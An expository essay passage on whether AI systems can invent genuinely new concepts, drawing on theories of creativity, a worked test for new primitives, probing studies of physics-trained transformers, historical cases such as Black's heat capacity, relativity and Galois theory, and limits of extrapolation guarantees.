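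Another participant in the original discussion thought the distinction had little practical importance. They argued that people rarely invent powerful new concepts, and that these spread slowly, so a system that skilfully used the concepts already in books might become far more capable than humans, and even improve itself, without inventing any. Someone else objected in 2023 that models weren't yet skilled at using existing concepts, but that objection is much weaker now. Even if a system could become that capable without new concepts, we still wouldn't know which questions it could answer, and some may need a concept that isn't in the books.

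### Changing the rules

Margaret Boden distinguished three types of creativity in *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010). Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. The other two types involve a conceptual space, Boden's term for a structured style of thought such as chess, the sonnet or a theory in chemistry. Exploratory creativity means finding something new that the space already allowed. Transformational creativity means changing the space itself, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before.

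Angular momentum looks combinational on this scheme, since its formula multiplies and subtracts quantities physicists already had. The relativity of simultaneity looks transformational, because it removes a rule every earlier answer had obeyed. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025) also classes relativity as transformational, along with the Copernican view of the solar system and non-Euclidean geometry. The paper represents a conceptual space as a graph and proves that changes to the axioms have the most potential to transform it.

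Alan Bundy, commenting on Boden's essay, argued that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred. His example was rugby. A team that finds a new tactic within the rules is exploring, and the governing body transforms the game when it changes those rules. But the governing body is also exploring the space of possible rule changes, guided by concerns such as speed and safety. So whether an idea required a new space depends on how large a space we started with.

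In *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), for example, a language model first proposes altered rules for a problem, while keeping the requirements that can't change, and then looks for a solution under the new rules. This is transformational in Boden's terms, but in Bundy's the model is exploring a space of rule sets, and the designers have chosen which features of the problem must stay fixed.

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, held that AI can model all three types. She didn't think changing the rules was the hard part for a program. Evolutionary art programs did it by altering their own rules at random, but a person usually had to pick out the results worth keeping. Benson-Tilsen made a similar point about mathematics. A short script could print thousands of definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", and some would probably be new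 and useful. He would be much more impressed by a model that was the first to come up with one of the standard notions of curvature.

### Fitting into what is already there

Benson-Tilsen has a classification of his own, based on how something new connects to the rest of a mind. He explains the kinds mostly by analogy:

| Kind of novelty | Relation to what was there before | In a computer program | In a language |
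|---|---|---|---|
| Endosystemic | Fits in beside existing elements, in the way they already fit together | Adding a function | A new word |
| Diasystemic | Consists of coordinated changes to many existing elements | Rewriting the code in a different style that reveals its structure | A change in grammar |
| Parasystemic | Forms a close-knit part with loose links to the rest | Using a library | Scientific jargon |
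| Ectosystemic | Is barely connected to the rest | Exchanging data with a separate program | Meeting a foreign language |

The red category is plainly endosystemic. The clearest diasystemic example is the switch from words to symbols in algebra. People once wrote equations out in words, and writing x² − x + 1 = 0 instead changed how they did nearly everything in the subject, although each equation meant the same as before.

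This classification separates whether an idea is new from how much else has to change to accommodate it. Benson-Tilsen thinks most new ideas are endosystemic, so a concept can be entirely new without being hard to fit in. The physicist in 1900 needed more than an extra word, because a new meaning for "at the same time" also affects length and speed.

The kinds overlap, and the same idea can belong to different kinds for different people. Physics students who learn quantum mechanics still use everyday physics for everyday objects. Benson-Tilsen therefore suspects that quantum mechanics is parasystemic for most people, although others cite it as a standard example of a change in basic concepts. He offers no way to measure any of this, so we can't use the classification to settle a disputed case.

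### A test that counts symbols

Cao and Yang call the difficulty of inventing new primitives, as opposed to recombining existing ones, the vocabulary gap. They call the difficulty of judging which new primitives are worth keeping the verifier gap. Their test for a new primitive involves measurement. The primitive must shorten the descriptions of a family of tasks by more than its own definition adds, and it must make some task solvable within the search budget that wasn't before. The saving must be spread over many tasks because almost any label shortens the description of something. "Number" is valuable because it applies to every collection of objects, including ones nobody has seen yet.

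A toy example shows how the test works. Take a language with ten symbols for writing programs about lists of numbers, and suppose that "the largest number in this list" takes four symbols to write. The family has three tasks:

- Double the largest number, which takes six symbols.
- Subtract one from the largest number, which also takes six.
- Find the difference between the largest numbers in two lists, which takes ten.

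The learner tries up to two million programs, shortest first. There are 1,111,110 programs of up to six symbols and about ten million of exactly seven, so it solves the first two tasks and fails on the third.

Now add a single symbol for "largest". The solutions shrink to three, three and four symbols. The learner has eleven symbols to choose from, which raises the number of programs of up to six symbols to 1,948,716, but this is still within the budget. The third task is now solvable, so "largest" meets the second condition. (A twelfth symbol would raise the count to about 3.3 million, so the learner could no longer search all the six-symbol programs. Even a useless primitive has a price.)

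The flaw in the definition is its condition about shortening. An unsolved task counts as infinitely long, so the old total is 6 + 6 + ∞, which is infinite. The new total is 4 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 14, including four symbols to define "largest". Any finite total is smaller than the old one, so "largest" would have met the condition even if it had taken a billion symbols to define.

A worthless primitive can pass too. For example, one new symbol could stand for the entire ten-symbol answer to the third task. It would not help with the other two tasks, and it is the kind of one-off label that Cao and Yang wanted to exclude. But it would make the third task solvable with one symbol, so the total falls from infinity to 10 + 6 + 6 + 1 = 23.

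The problem is general because the second condition requires at least one previously unsolvable task, which makes the old total infinite. If every task in the family is solvable afterwards, the first condition holds automatically. If any task remains unsolvable, the new total is also infinite, and the first condition fails however useful the primitive is. The comparison of lengths therefore never affects the result.

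The simplest repair is to keep the budget in the second condition and drop it from the first, so that each task counts at the length of its shortest solution whether or not the learner could find it:

| | Old language | With "largest" | With the one-off symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the largest | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Subtract one from the largest | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Difference between two largest | 10 | 4 | 1 |
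| Defining the new symbol | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 22 | 14 | 23 |

"Largest" now passes, since 14 is less than 22, and the one-off symbol fails. Cao and Yang already mention the quantity this repair needs, the length of the shortest program with no limit on search. No algorithm can compute it in general, so in practice we would have to use the shortest known solutions. The repair also assumes that the old language can express every solution at some length, and the infinity returns if it can't.

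DreamCoder avoids the problem differently. It chooses what to add to its library based on the combined length of the library and the programs it has already found, and that length doesn't include unsolved tasks. In *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) gave the system 109 list-processing tasks, including learning to sort a list from a handful of examples. Over repeated rounds it built functions for filtering a list, then for finding the maximum, then for finding the nth largest number. With these, it found in under ten minutes a program that sorts a list in five function calls, by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The same program takes 32 calls in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

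Even after the repair, the test measures how useful a combination is to a particular searcher with particular tasks. Angular momentum passes easily for anyone who does mechanics, but "red and smaller than a microwave" would also pass for someone whose job was to sort kitchen goods by colour and size.

The starting language also matters. Cao and Yang recall the Automated Mathematician, an early program by Douglas Lenat that seemed to discover mathematical concepts by changing small pieces of code. Lenat later concluded that much of its success came from the programming language, in which random changes often produced meaningful mathematics.

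### Three ways for a concept to be absent

Cao and Yang also describe a thought experiment. Take a model that has never seen any mathematics and show it five apples, seven chairs and three people. Would it form the concept of number? They say that no current system does this. But the answer depends on what forming a concept means, and so does the result of the angular momentum test. People who say that a concept was absent from a model's training could mean any of three things:

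- **The word is absent.** No training text contains "angular momentum" or a synonym.
- **No definition is written down.** The text may describe planets and skaters, and may even use the term, but it never explains which quantity the term refers to.
- **No internal feature represents it.** Nothing in the network's internal activity tracks the quantity. This is a fact about the trained model, so nobody can establish it by searching the text.

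Cao and Yang note that a new concept is sometimes just a new, stable meaning for an old word. Physicists in 1900 often used the word "simultaneous", for example, but they lacked the concept it came to express in special relativity.

A network can also have the feature without the word, because training rewards it for accurate predictions and some quantities are useful for making them. Suppose a network has to predict a planet's next position from its last two. For short time steps,

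next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms are simple arithmetic on the inputs. The network has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, so accurate prediction requires something equivalent to the force.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers only on the coordinates of simulated orbits. They then used linear probing to look for a weighted sum of the network's internal activations that matched the gravitational force. When the network was given only two positions, the best match accounted for about 99.9% of the variation in the force. When it was given 100, the figure was about 90%, and the network instead represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. With that many positions, it could fit a curve and continue it, as Kepler did. The training data contained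 no words, so force was absent in the first two senses but present in the third.

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that compresses observations into a few numbers and answers questions from those numbers alone. To predict the motion of two colliding particles, the network used their total angular momentum. In another experiment, it received the positions of Mars and the Sun as seen from Earth and converted them to angles as seen from the Sun. The researchers had helped by requiring the stored numbers to change by a constant amount at each step, which suits circular orbits around the Sun. Boden would call these ideas psychologically new, meaning new to whoever has them, rather than historically new.

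A network that has a concept in a useful sense should be able to apply it to a new task, and finding a feature with a probe doesn't prove that it can. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer that predicted orbits accurately, then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples to predict forces. Its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed between parts of the data. Liu and colleagues think the network failed partly because its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins without indicating which bins were next to each other. But their own evidence comes from probes, and as Vafa and colleagues point out, a probe can't show which of several readable quantities a network relies on.

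Removing a concept from a language model's training data is harder than removing the word for it. A model that never reads "angular momentum" may still read that skaters spin faster when they pull in their arms, and that planets move faster when closer to the Sun. *Rewriting History* (2025) tested deletion with facts, which are simpler than concepts. Removing the documents relevant to a fact made models less likely to learn it, but didn't always stop them.

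In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether models about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could discover the concept of zero in simple arithmetic. None could at test time, even those first trained on language. They improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples, and language training roughly halved the number they needed. This fits the idea that ordinary text gives a model some of the material for a concept it doesn't yet have, though results from models this small are weak evidence about current ones.

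If a model passed Benson-Tilsen's test, it might have formed the concept while working on the problems, or it might have had the feature since training but not used it until the problems required it. Probing the model before showing it any problems could help distinguish these cases. Researchers can do that for angular momentum because they know the formula, but they wouldn't know what to probe for if nobody had formed the concept yet.

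## Which discoveries needed concepts that earlier scientists lacked?

Historians can study what scientists asked, measured and wrote as they struggled with questions before some now-familiar concept existed. They have to use past cases because nobody can examine a concept that people have yet to form. Three well-documented cases are the separation of heat from temperature, Einstein's two theories of relativity, and the search for a formula for solving fifth-degree equations.

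### Heat and temperature

In 1667 a group of experimenters in Florence, the Accademia del Cimento, wanted to know "the degree of heat that keeps tin melted". According to *Heat* (Fenby, 1987), they melted some tin, added it to water and measured how much the water warmed up. But the warming depends on the amount of tin as well as how hot it is, so twice as much tin would have warmed the water more without being any hotter.

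Today we distinguish the tin's temperature from the heat it gives to the water. Two identical cups of hot water give off twice as much heat as one, but temperatures don't add, so combining a cup at 80 degrees with a cup at 100 makes two cups at 90, not at 180. In *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, Carey (1988) summarises a study of the Florentines' work that she and Marianne Wiser published in 1983. The Florentines used a single notion, "degree of heat", which sometimes referred to temperature and sometimes to an amount of heat. They never measured the two separately or asked how one depended on the other.

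Carey considers two other explanations. The Florentines might have lacked one of the concepts altogether, or they might have had both and believed that heat and temperature always rise together, so that either could stand in for the other. She argues against both explanations because the single notion in their theory had an intensity, as temperature does, and a strength that produced effects, as an amount of heat does. This is fairly convincing, although people can draw distinctions they never write down.

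Some true statements sound like nonsense to someone who doesn't distinguish heat from temperature. One example is that melting ice absorbs a lot of heat without getting any hotter.

Joseph Black, who taught chemistry at Glasgow and then Edinburgh, separated the two ideas around 1760. He relied on an experiment from the 1720s, in which the instrument maker Daniel Fahrenheit mixed water and mercury at different temperatures for the chemist Herman Boerhaave. Black, in *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry*, explains it with an example. (John Robison edited the lectures after Black's death, and Fenby warns that Robison's prejudices make the edition unreliable in places.)

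Mix water at 100 degrees with an equal volume of mercury at 150. Let C₁ and C₂ be the weights that the water and the mercury carry in the average. The final temperature is then

T = (100 C₁ + 150 C₂) / (C₁ + C₂)

Boerhaave thought that equal volumes held equal heat, so C₁ = C₂ and T = 125. More commonly, people thought that the heat needed to warm a body was proportional to its quantity of matter. Mercury is about 13 times as dense as water, so C₂ would be 13 times C₁ and T would be about 146. According to Black, the mixture actually comes to 120.

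Black reasoned that the water gains exactly the heat that the mercury loses. The water has warmed by 20 degrees and the mercury has cooled by 30, so

20 C₁ = 30 C₂, which gives C₂ = ⅔ C₁

Black called C a body's capacity for heat. The same ratio predicts 130 degrees if the water starts at 150 and the mercury at 100. It also predicts that three measures of mercury and two of water will settle halfway, at 125. Fahrenheit had reported this, and Black seems to have built his example from it. The numbers were rough. With modern values, C₂ is about 0.45 C₁, and equal measures of water at 100 and mercury at 150 would settle at about 116. But any such ratio shows that mercury's capacity follows neither its volume nor its weight, so it has to be measured.

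Explaining melting required a second new idea. When Black began lecturing in 1757, the accepted view was that ice at its melting point needs only a little more heat to become water. He objected that, if this were true, a thaw would melt all the snow almost at once and cause terrible floods. Fahrenheit had noticed that water cooled below its freezing point becomes warmer when it suddenly freezes. Black concluded that ice absorbs a large amount of heat as it melts and that water releases it again on freezing. He called this heat latent because a thermometer doesn't register it.

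He and his students measured the latent heat of melting ice a few years later. Equal weights of boiling water at 212°F and ice at 32°F would average 122°F, but the mixture came to 50°F. The hot water had cooled by 162 degrees and the melted ice had warmed by only 18. The latent heat would therefore have warmed the same weight of water by the difference, 144 degrees. Another method gave 140. Fenby calculates that the average of the two results is within about 2% of the modern value.

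Chemists could now answer questions that earlier chemists could barely ask. By 1780 there was a published table of heat capacities. In the winter of 1782–83 Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace measured the heat a guinea pig gave off by weighing the ice it melted. The thermometer also became easier to understand. If someone mixes equal weights of water at two temperatures and the thermometer reads halfway between them, its degrees represent equal amounts of heat. The 2011 article *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* argues that Black's work first made it possible, in about 1760, to distinguish such an instrument from one that only shows which of two things is hotter.

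Another example is the freezing point of mercury. In St Petersburg in 1759, J. A. Braun froze mercury and saw his thermometer fall by hundreds of degrees, so he put the freezing point at −346 or colder. *After chemistry and electricity, heat*, a chapter on the chemist Henry Cavendish, describes how Black and Cavendish each found the mistake. Braun's thermometer had fallen so far because the mercury inside it shrank as it froze. A substance stays at its freezing point while it gives up its latent heat, so a thermometer standing in slowly freezing mercury will show the freezing point. Thomas Hutchins tried this at Hudson's Bay in 1781, and the reading stayed at about −40.

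The computer scientist John McCarthy (1983) wrote to Carey that he was interested in the symptoms by which people can recognize that they are using a confused concept. In this case the symptom was Fahrenheit's result, which fitted neither rule for distributing heat. Boerhaave saw that it contradicted the rule about quantity of matter and concluded that heat must follow volume, although the result contradicted that rule too. Black reinterpreted the result about thirty years later.

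### Simultaneity

Late nineteenth-century physicists wanted to know how fast the Earth moves through the aether, the supposed medium for light. The best-known attempt to measure this, by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley in 1887, detected no motion.

Hendrik Lorentz could explain the result without a new concept of time. He assumed that bodies shrink in the direction of their motion through the aether, and he introduced a "local time" as an aid to calculation. In its final form it is

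t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where t is ordinary time, x is position, v is the speed of the moving system and c is the speed of light. Poincaré showed in 1900 that local time is roughly what moving observers would read if they set their clocks by light signals and ignored their own motion. But Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, notes that Poincaré regarded t′ as a fictitious time. As long as "time" meant the one true time of the aether, nobody could consistently add that t′ was just as real.

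Einstein removed the assumption of one true time by defining what it means for distant clocks to agree. Suppose that light leaves clock A when it reads 0, reflects off clock B and returns when A reads 8. The clocks agree if B read 4 at the reflection. Any observer in steady motion can follow this procedure, but different observers get different answers. Take two flashes four light-seconds apart that are simultaneous for one observer, both at t = 0. For another who passes the nearer flash at 0.6 times the speed of light, heading towards the farther one, the farther flash happens at

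t′ = (0 − 0.6 × 4) / 0.8 = −3 seconds

The nearer flash is still at zero, so this observer says that the farther one happened three seconds earlier.

The new concept made the original question pointless, since the theory doesn't need an aether and the Earth has no speed through it. The theory also implied that moving clocks run slow and that energy has mass. However, Lorentz's theory predicted the same results for the experiments of the time, so physicists could explain the failure to detect the aether without the new concept. The concept was more useful when Einstein turned to gravity.

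### Gravity

In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance. If observers disagree about which events are simultaneous, "instantly" no longer has a single meaning, so Einstein needed a different law of gravity. Zahavy follows the historian John Norton's account of how Einstein found it, and uses the story to argue that language models can't make such discoveries.

The available vocabulary divided motion into two kinds. A body moves steadily in a straight line if no force acts on it, and gravity is a force that pulls it off that line. For a falling body Newton's laws give

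m_i a = m_g g

where a is the acceleration, g is the strength of gravity, m_i measures how hard the body is to accelerate, and m_g measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. Experiments had shown very precisely that m_i and m_g are equal, which is why all bodies fall at the same rate, but Newton's theory gave no reason for it.

In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He concluded that the effects of gravity in a small region are the same as the effects of acceleration, which is now called the equivalence principle. If a rocket far from any star accelerates steadily, dropped objects will seem to fall to its floor exactly as they do on Earth. The principle makes little sense in Newtonian terms, because a real force pulls on the objects on Earth but not on those in the rocket.

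Before he had a full theory, Einstein used the principle to predict that gravity slows clocks and bends light. In 1911 he calculated that starlight passing the edge of the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). This is about half the correct value, because his calculation left out the curvature of space.

Einstein saw the importance of curvature in 1912 and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help. Bernhard Riemann had already described curved spaces of any number of dimensions in 1854, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had published a systematic way to calculate with them around 1900. Einstein and Grossmann replaced Newton's single number for the strength of gravity at a point with ten numbers, which together determine distances and times between neighbouring points.

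Einstein and Grossmann came very close to the final equations of general relativity within months of starting work together, then rejected them. Any new theory had to agree with Newton's where gravity is weak and steady, and they thought theirs didn't. According to Norton, the mistake lay in Einstein's expectation that in such a field only the rate of clocks would vary and space would stay flat. In the final theory, space curves too. So in 1913 they published a more complicated theory with no clear geometric meaning.

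By the summer of 1915 Einstein knew that the 1913 theory gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and couldn't handle rotation. In November he presented four papers in four weeks, and the last contained the equations that physicists still use:

R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, T_ik describes the matter and energy in it, and κ is a constant. A week earlier, Einstein had used a nearly finished version of the theory to calculate Mercury's orbit, which turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had tried to explain this long-known excess with an unseen planet they called Vulcan, but Einstein's theory gave the right figure without one.

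Historians disagree about how Einstein corrected his 1913 theory of gravity. Norton emphasises his return to the mathematics he had abandoned. Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn argue that he mainly changed which expression represented the gravitational field. On Norton's account, an error rather than a missing concept caused the delay after 1912. If Janssen and Renn are right, one more small conceptual change was necessary. On either account, Einstein reached the final theory eight years after he arrived at the equivalence principle.

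### The quintic equation

The equation x² + bx + c = 0 has the solutions

x = (−b ± √(b² − 4c)) / 2

In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians found similar formulas for equations of the third and fourth degree that used only arithmetic and radicals (square roots, cube roots and so on). For more than two hundred years, mathematicians looked for a formula for the fifth-degree equation, the quintic.

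In 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange explained why the known formulas for solving polynomial equations worked. They depend on expressions that take few values when we rearrange the solutions. A fourth-degree equation has four solutions, which we can arrange in 24 ways, but x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ takes only three different values, so we can find it by solving an easier, third-degree equation. For a fifth-degree equation, Lagrange's method led to a sixth-degree equation, which is harder to solve than the original.

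Unlike the Florentines, Lagrange could state his question perfectly well. Niels Henrik Abel answered it in 1824, after an incomplete proof by Paolo Ruffini in 1799. No general formula exists. Pierre Wantzel published a shorter version of the argument in 1845, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose there is a formula. It starts from the coefficients and adds radicals one at a time. Abel showed that we can write each radical as an expression in the solutions x₁ to x₅ using only arithmetic, so we can ask how it changes when we rearrange them.
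2. The coefficients stay the same under every rearrangement. Let z be the first radical, so that zⁿ is a quantity calculated from the coefficients.
3. Rotate three solutions, so that x₁ becomes x₂, x₂ becomes x₃ and x₃ becomes x₁. Since zⁿ stays the same, z can only become ωz for some number ω with ωⁿ = 1. Three such rotations restore the original order, so ω³ = 1.
4. In the same way, rotating all five solutions multiplies z by a number whose fifth power is 1.
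5. We can produce any rotation of three solutions by doing two suitable rotations of all five. So ω⁵ = 1 as well. The only number that satisfies both conditions is 1, which means that z doesn't change.
6. The next radical starts from quantities that don't change, so the same reasoning applies to it and to all later ones. The formula's result therefore can't change when we rotate three solutions. But the result is supposed to be x₁, which becomes x₂.

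The proof doesn't apply to equations of lower degree because they don't have five solutions to rotate. It rearranges solutions but doesn't use the concept of a group, a collection of rearrangements that mathematicians study as an object in its own right.

Abel's theorem leaves open which quintics can be solved in radicals. Some can, such as x⁵ − 2 = 0, and others can't, such as x⁵ − x − 1 = 0. Abel was working on how to tell them apart when he died in 1829, and Évariste Galois had found the answer by 1831.

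Galois assigned each equation a group, made up of the rearrangements of its solutions that preserve every algebraic relation between them with rational coefficients. For example, x⁴ − 5x² + 6 = 0 has the solutions √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. We can swap √2 with −√2, because each gives 2 when squared and their sum is zero either way. We can't swap √2 with √3, because their squares differ. The group contains only four of the 24 possible rearrangements: leaving every solution in place, swapping the first pair, swapping the second pair, and swapping both pairs.

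An equation has solutions in radicals exactly when we can shrink its group in steps to the single rearrangement that does nothing. Each step must divide the group's size by a prime number, and each smaller group must stay the same when we relabel the solutions using any rearrangement from the group before it. For the fourth-degree example, the sizes are 4, 2 and 1. For x⁵ − 2 = 0, they are 20, 10, 5 and 1. For x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, the size goes from 120 to 60, and no further step is possible.

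This criterion covers every equation of every degree, and Abel's theorem follows from it. Galois admitted that the calculations would often be impractical. The French Academy rejected his paper in 1831, and it appeared in print only in 1846, fourteen years after his death.

### Needing a concept and profiting from one

A question needs a concept if nobody can state the question or its answer without that concept or an equivalent. A concept is helpful but not needed if it only makes the answer shorter, more general or easier to find. By this standard, the quintic question did not need groups, but it benefited from Lagrange's focus on rearrangements and perhaps needed it, since all the early proofs depend on rearrangements. There is a stronger case that the question of which equations have solutions in radicals needed groups, though people could still state it without them.

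The heat case contains both kinds of question. Someone with no concept of heat capacity could still predict the temperatures of mixtures from a table, with entries such as "count three measures of mercury as two of water". But they would need a separate entry for every pair of substances, or 1,225 entries for 50 substances. Using heat capacities, they would need only 49 comparisons with water, because the ratio of mercury to oil follows from their ratios to water. However, unless they distinguished heat from temperature, they couldn't even ask how much heat melting ice absorbs while its temperature stays the same.

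Whether relativity needed new concepts depends on what people wanted to explain. Lorentz could account for the aether experiments while keeping a single true time. It is much harder to see how anyone could have written down the 1915 equations of general relativity without something like curved spacetime. Physicists have since derived them from a field in flat spacetime, but they already knew the equations, so this is weak evidence about what was possible in 1907, when Einstein began working on gravity. We only know how a discovery was made, so any claim that it needed a particular concept is partly a guess about whether it could have been made without one.

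### Kuhn and translation

Thomas Kuhn gave a general account of such cases in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that theories from before and after a scientific revolution are incommensurable, which means they have no common language in which scientists can fully compare them. He later narrowed this claim to "local" incommensurability, in which only a small cluster of terms can't be translated and the rest of the language stays the same.

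Carey's example is phlogiston, a substance that many eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies gave off. Joseph Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" was oxygen in some experiments and air enriched with oxygen in others. A translator could choose the right modern phrase each time, but the translated text would no longer make sense as a whole. Priestley used one term because he believed that everything dephlogisticated shared an essential property.

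Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, lists several ways concepts can change, including splitting one concept in two, merging two into one, and reanalysing a property as a relation, as Newton did with weight. Splitting a concept isn't enough to make the old and new concepts incommensurable. A two-year-old who learns to tell collies from poodles still has a use for "dog", whereas nothing in later physics corresponds to the Florentine notion of heat. Simultaneity fits the pattern of reanalysis, since a relation between two events became one that also involves an observer's motion. Kuhn's account doesn't fit the work on the quintic, because Galois added a concept without changing the meaning of Abel's terms.

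The main objection is that historians routinely explain old theories in modern language. Donald Davidson made this objection in 1974, pointing out that Kuhn himself described the supposedly untranslatable views in ordinary English. Carey reports Kuhn's reply that a historian learns the old language as an anthropologist would and then teaches it to readers. This is more than translation, and it works because most of the two languages overlap.

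The reply is good, but it also limits what incommensurability can explain. If a modern reader can learn the Florentine notion from a few pages, the Florentines could presumably have learned Black's distinction from a few pages too. A learner can grasp a concept that has no translation when a teacher already has it, but the Florentines had no such teacher.

### Stanford and the options nobody considers

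In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford points out that scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they have thought of. This problem of unconceived alternatives doesn't depend on translation. Suppose there is a 60% chance that scientists have thought of the true theory and that, if they have, the evidence makes one theory 95% likely. That theory is then only 57% likely to be true.

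Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that were well supported by the evidence they had and that later scientists accepted. His main examples come from nineteenth-century biology. Charles Darwin proposed that cells throughout the body shed particles that collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might be alike because the same hereditary material shaped both. Boerhaave's mistake about heat fits this pattern well, since he rejected one rule and accepted the other when both were wrong.

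Critics such as Michael Devitt reply that past failures are a poor guide to present science. There are now far more scientists, with better methods, and a community may think of options that individuals miss. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants make modern science more conservative, so it may explore fewer radical ideas. Both effects are plausible, but nobody knows which is larger because we can't count the theories that scientists fail to consider today.

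An unconceived theory also doesn't have to involve a new concept. Greek mathematicians studied the ellipse about two thousand years before Johannes Kepler, but his predecessors did not propose that planets move in ellipses. Stanford's argument is therefore a reason to expect missing answers, only some of which will require a missing concept.

### How much was already in print

The table orders the new concepts roughly by how fully their parts were available in the literature of their time, from most to least. The order is a judgement, partly because the parts are easier to recognise once we know what they were for.

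| New concept | Already in print | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Curved spacetime, 1912–15 | The mathematics of curved spaces, and a four-dimensional treatment of special relativity | The connection with gravity, and the equations that relate curvature to matter |
| Relative simultaneity, 1905 | Lorentz's formula and Poincaré's procedure with light signals | The claim that all the observers' times are equally real |
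| The group of an equation, 1831 | Lagrange's work on rearranging solutions, and Abel's proof | A group for each individual equation, and the criterion for radicals |
| Heat capacity and latent heat, about 1760 | Fahrenheit's results, and general ideas about quantity and intensity | A way to measure heat separately from temperature |
| The equivalence principle, 1907 | The equality of the two kinds of mass | The idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects |

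A discoverer may not have read work that was already in print. Einstein later said that in 1905 he didn't know Lorentz's most recent work. The general ideas behind the heat case were also very old. Fourteenth-century scholars such as Nicole Oresme distinguished the intensity of a quality from its total quantity, and used heat as an example. But they had no thermometers and did no mixing experiments, and *Elementary Concepts and Fundamental Laws of the Theory of Heat* dates the arrival of quantity of heat as a second concept to the middle of the eighteenth century.

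Even the equivalence principle had a precursor. Newton proved in 1687 that bodies accelerated equally in the same direction move relative to one another as they would without that acceleration. This let him study Jupiter and its moons almost as if the Sun weren't pulling on them. But he still counted the Sun's pull as a force, and no one questioned that for another 220 years.

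## Does a conceptual leap fall outside every guarantee?

Those who argue that conceptual novelty is a separate kind of difficulty conclude that no extrapolation guarantee covers a question that needs a missing concept. We can check this by identifying which condition of each guarantee such a question would break. The condition varies by theorem, and in a few cases the question may not break any.

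Black's mixing problem is a good test for the domain-adaptation bound. Under that bound, a function's error on new inputs is at most the sum of its training error, a divergence term and λ, the lowest combined error that any single hypothesis achieves on the training and new inputs. Suppose a learner has measured mixtures of hot and cold water and must then answer questions about mixtures of water and mercury. It has two hypotheses, that heat is proportional to volume and that heat is proportional to weight. Each question is whether a mixture will settle above a given temperature.

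For water alone, the two rules always agree and are always right, so the training error is zero. When equal volumes of water at 100 degrees and mercury at 150 are mixed, the volume rule predicts a final temperature of 125 and the weight rule predicts 146, but by Black's figures the mixture settles at 120. If the question is whether it will settle above 123, both rules wrongly answer yes. If all the mercury questions are like this one, the two rules never disagree, so the divergence term is also zero. But even the better rule is wrong about mercury every time, so λ is 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%. The learner can't detect this without mercury labels, because the two terms it can measure are both zero.

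Giving the learner the missing concept doesn't fix this. If we add a third hypothesis, that each substance has its own heat capacity and that mercury's is two-thirds of water's, λ falls to zero. But the new rule gives the same answer as the old ones for every water mixture and a different answer for every mercury mixture, so the divergence term rises to 1 and the bound still allows an error of 100%. The learner now has the right hypothesis available, but no evidence favoring it over the others until somebody measures a mixture that contains mercury.

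The theorems about size apply only when the target is linear once the designers have built in the right nonlinear operation. If the missing concept is that operation, the target lies outside the class of functions the network can extrapolate. This is why the graph networks of Xu and colleagues predicted gravity better on unseen masses and distances when the researchers supplied Newton's inverse-square quantity.

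In the theorems about length, a target can also lie outside the class, and the training data may not show it. For example, when the true rule is "exactly one 1", the learner limited to two-state automata can still fit all seven of its training strings. If it also trained on strings of three symbols, no two-state automaton would fit, which would at least show that the class doesn't contain the true rule.

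These theorems typically start from correct answers to all short inputs and extend them to long ones. But the 1900 question about simultaneity is short, so it would be one of the training inputs, and the guarantee would apply only if somebody had already answered it correctly.

The composition theorems require every component to appear in training. In a table of drug combinations, an untested drug is a row with no entries, and measurements of the other drugs give no information about it. A missing concept is usually a harder problem, because nobody has thought to add the row. The method of Šola and colleagues can infer unobserved interactions, but only between variables already in the data.

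Some discoveries change the rule for combining familiar parts, and the theorem of Wiedemer and colleagues takes that rule as given. Before 1905, physicists combined speeds by adding them. In special relativity, if a ship moves at half the speed of light and fires a probe forwards at half the speed of light relative to itself, the probe moves at four-fifths of the speed of light. A learner using the old rule would get this wrong even if it knew both speeds exactly.

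### A variable that never changes

Data can fail to reveal what is missing from them. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies how neural networks behave on a part of the input space that training leaves out entirely. For example, suppose that the inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1, the target is the product x₁x₂, and x₁ is 1 in every training example. The target then always equals x₂ in training, so the data cannot show whether the rule is x₁x₂ or just x₂.

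| x₁ | x₂ | Target x₁x₂ | Alternative x₂ | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | No |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | No |

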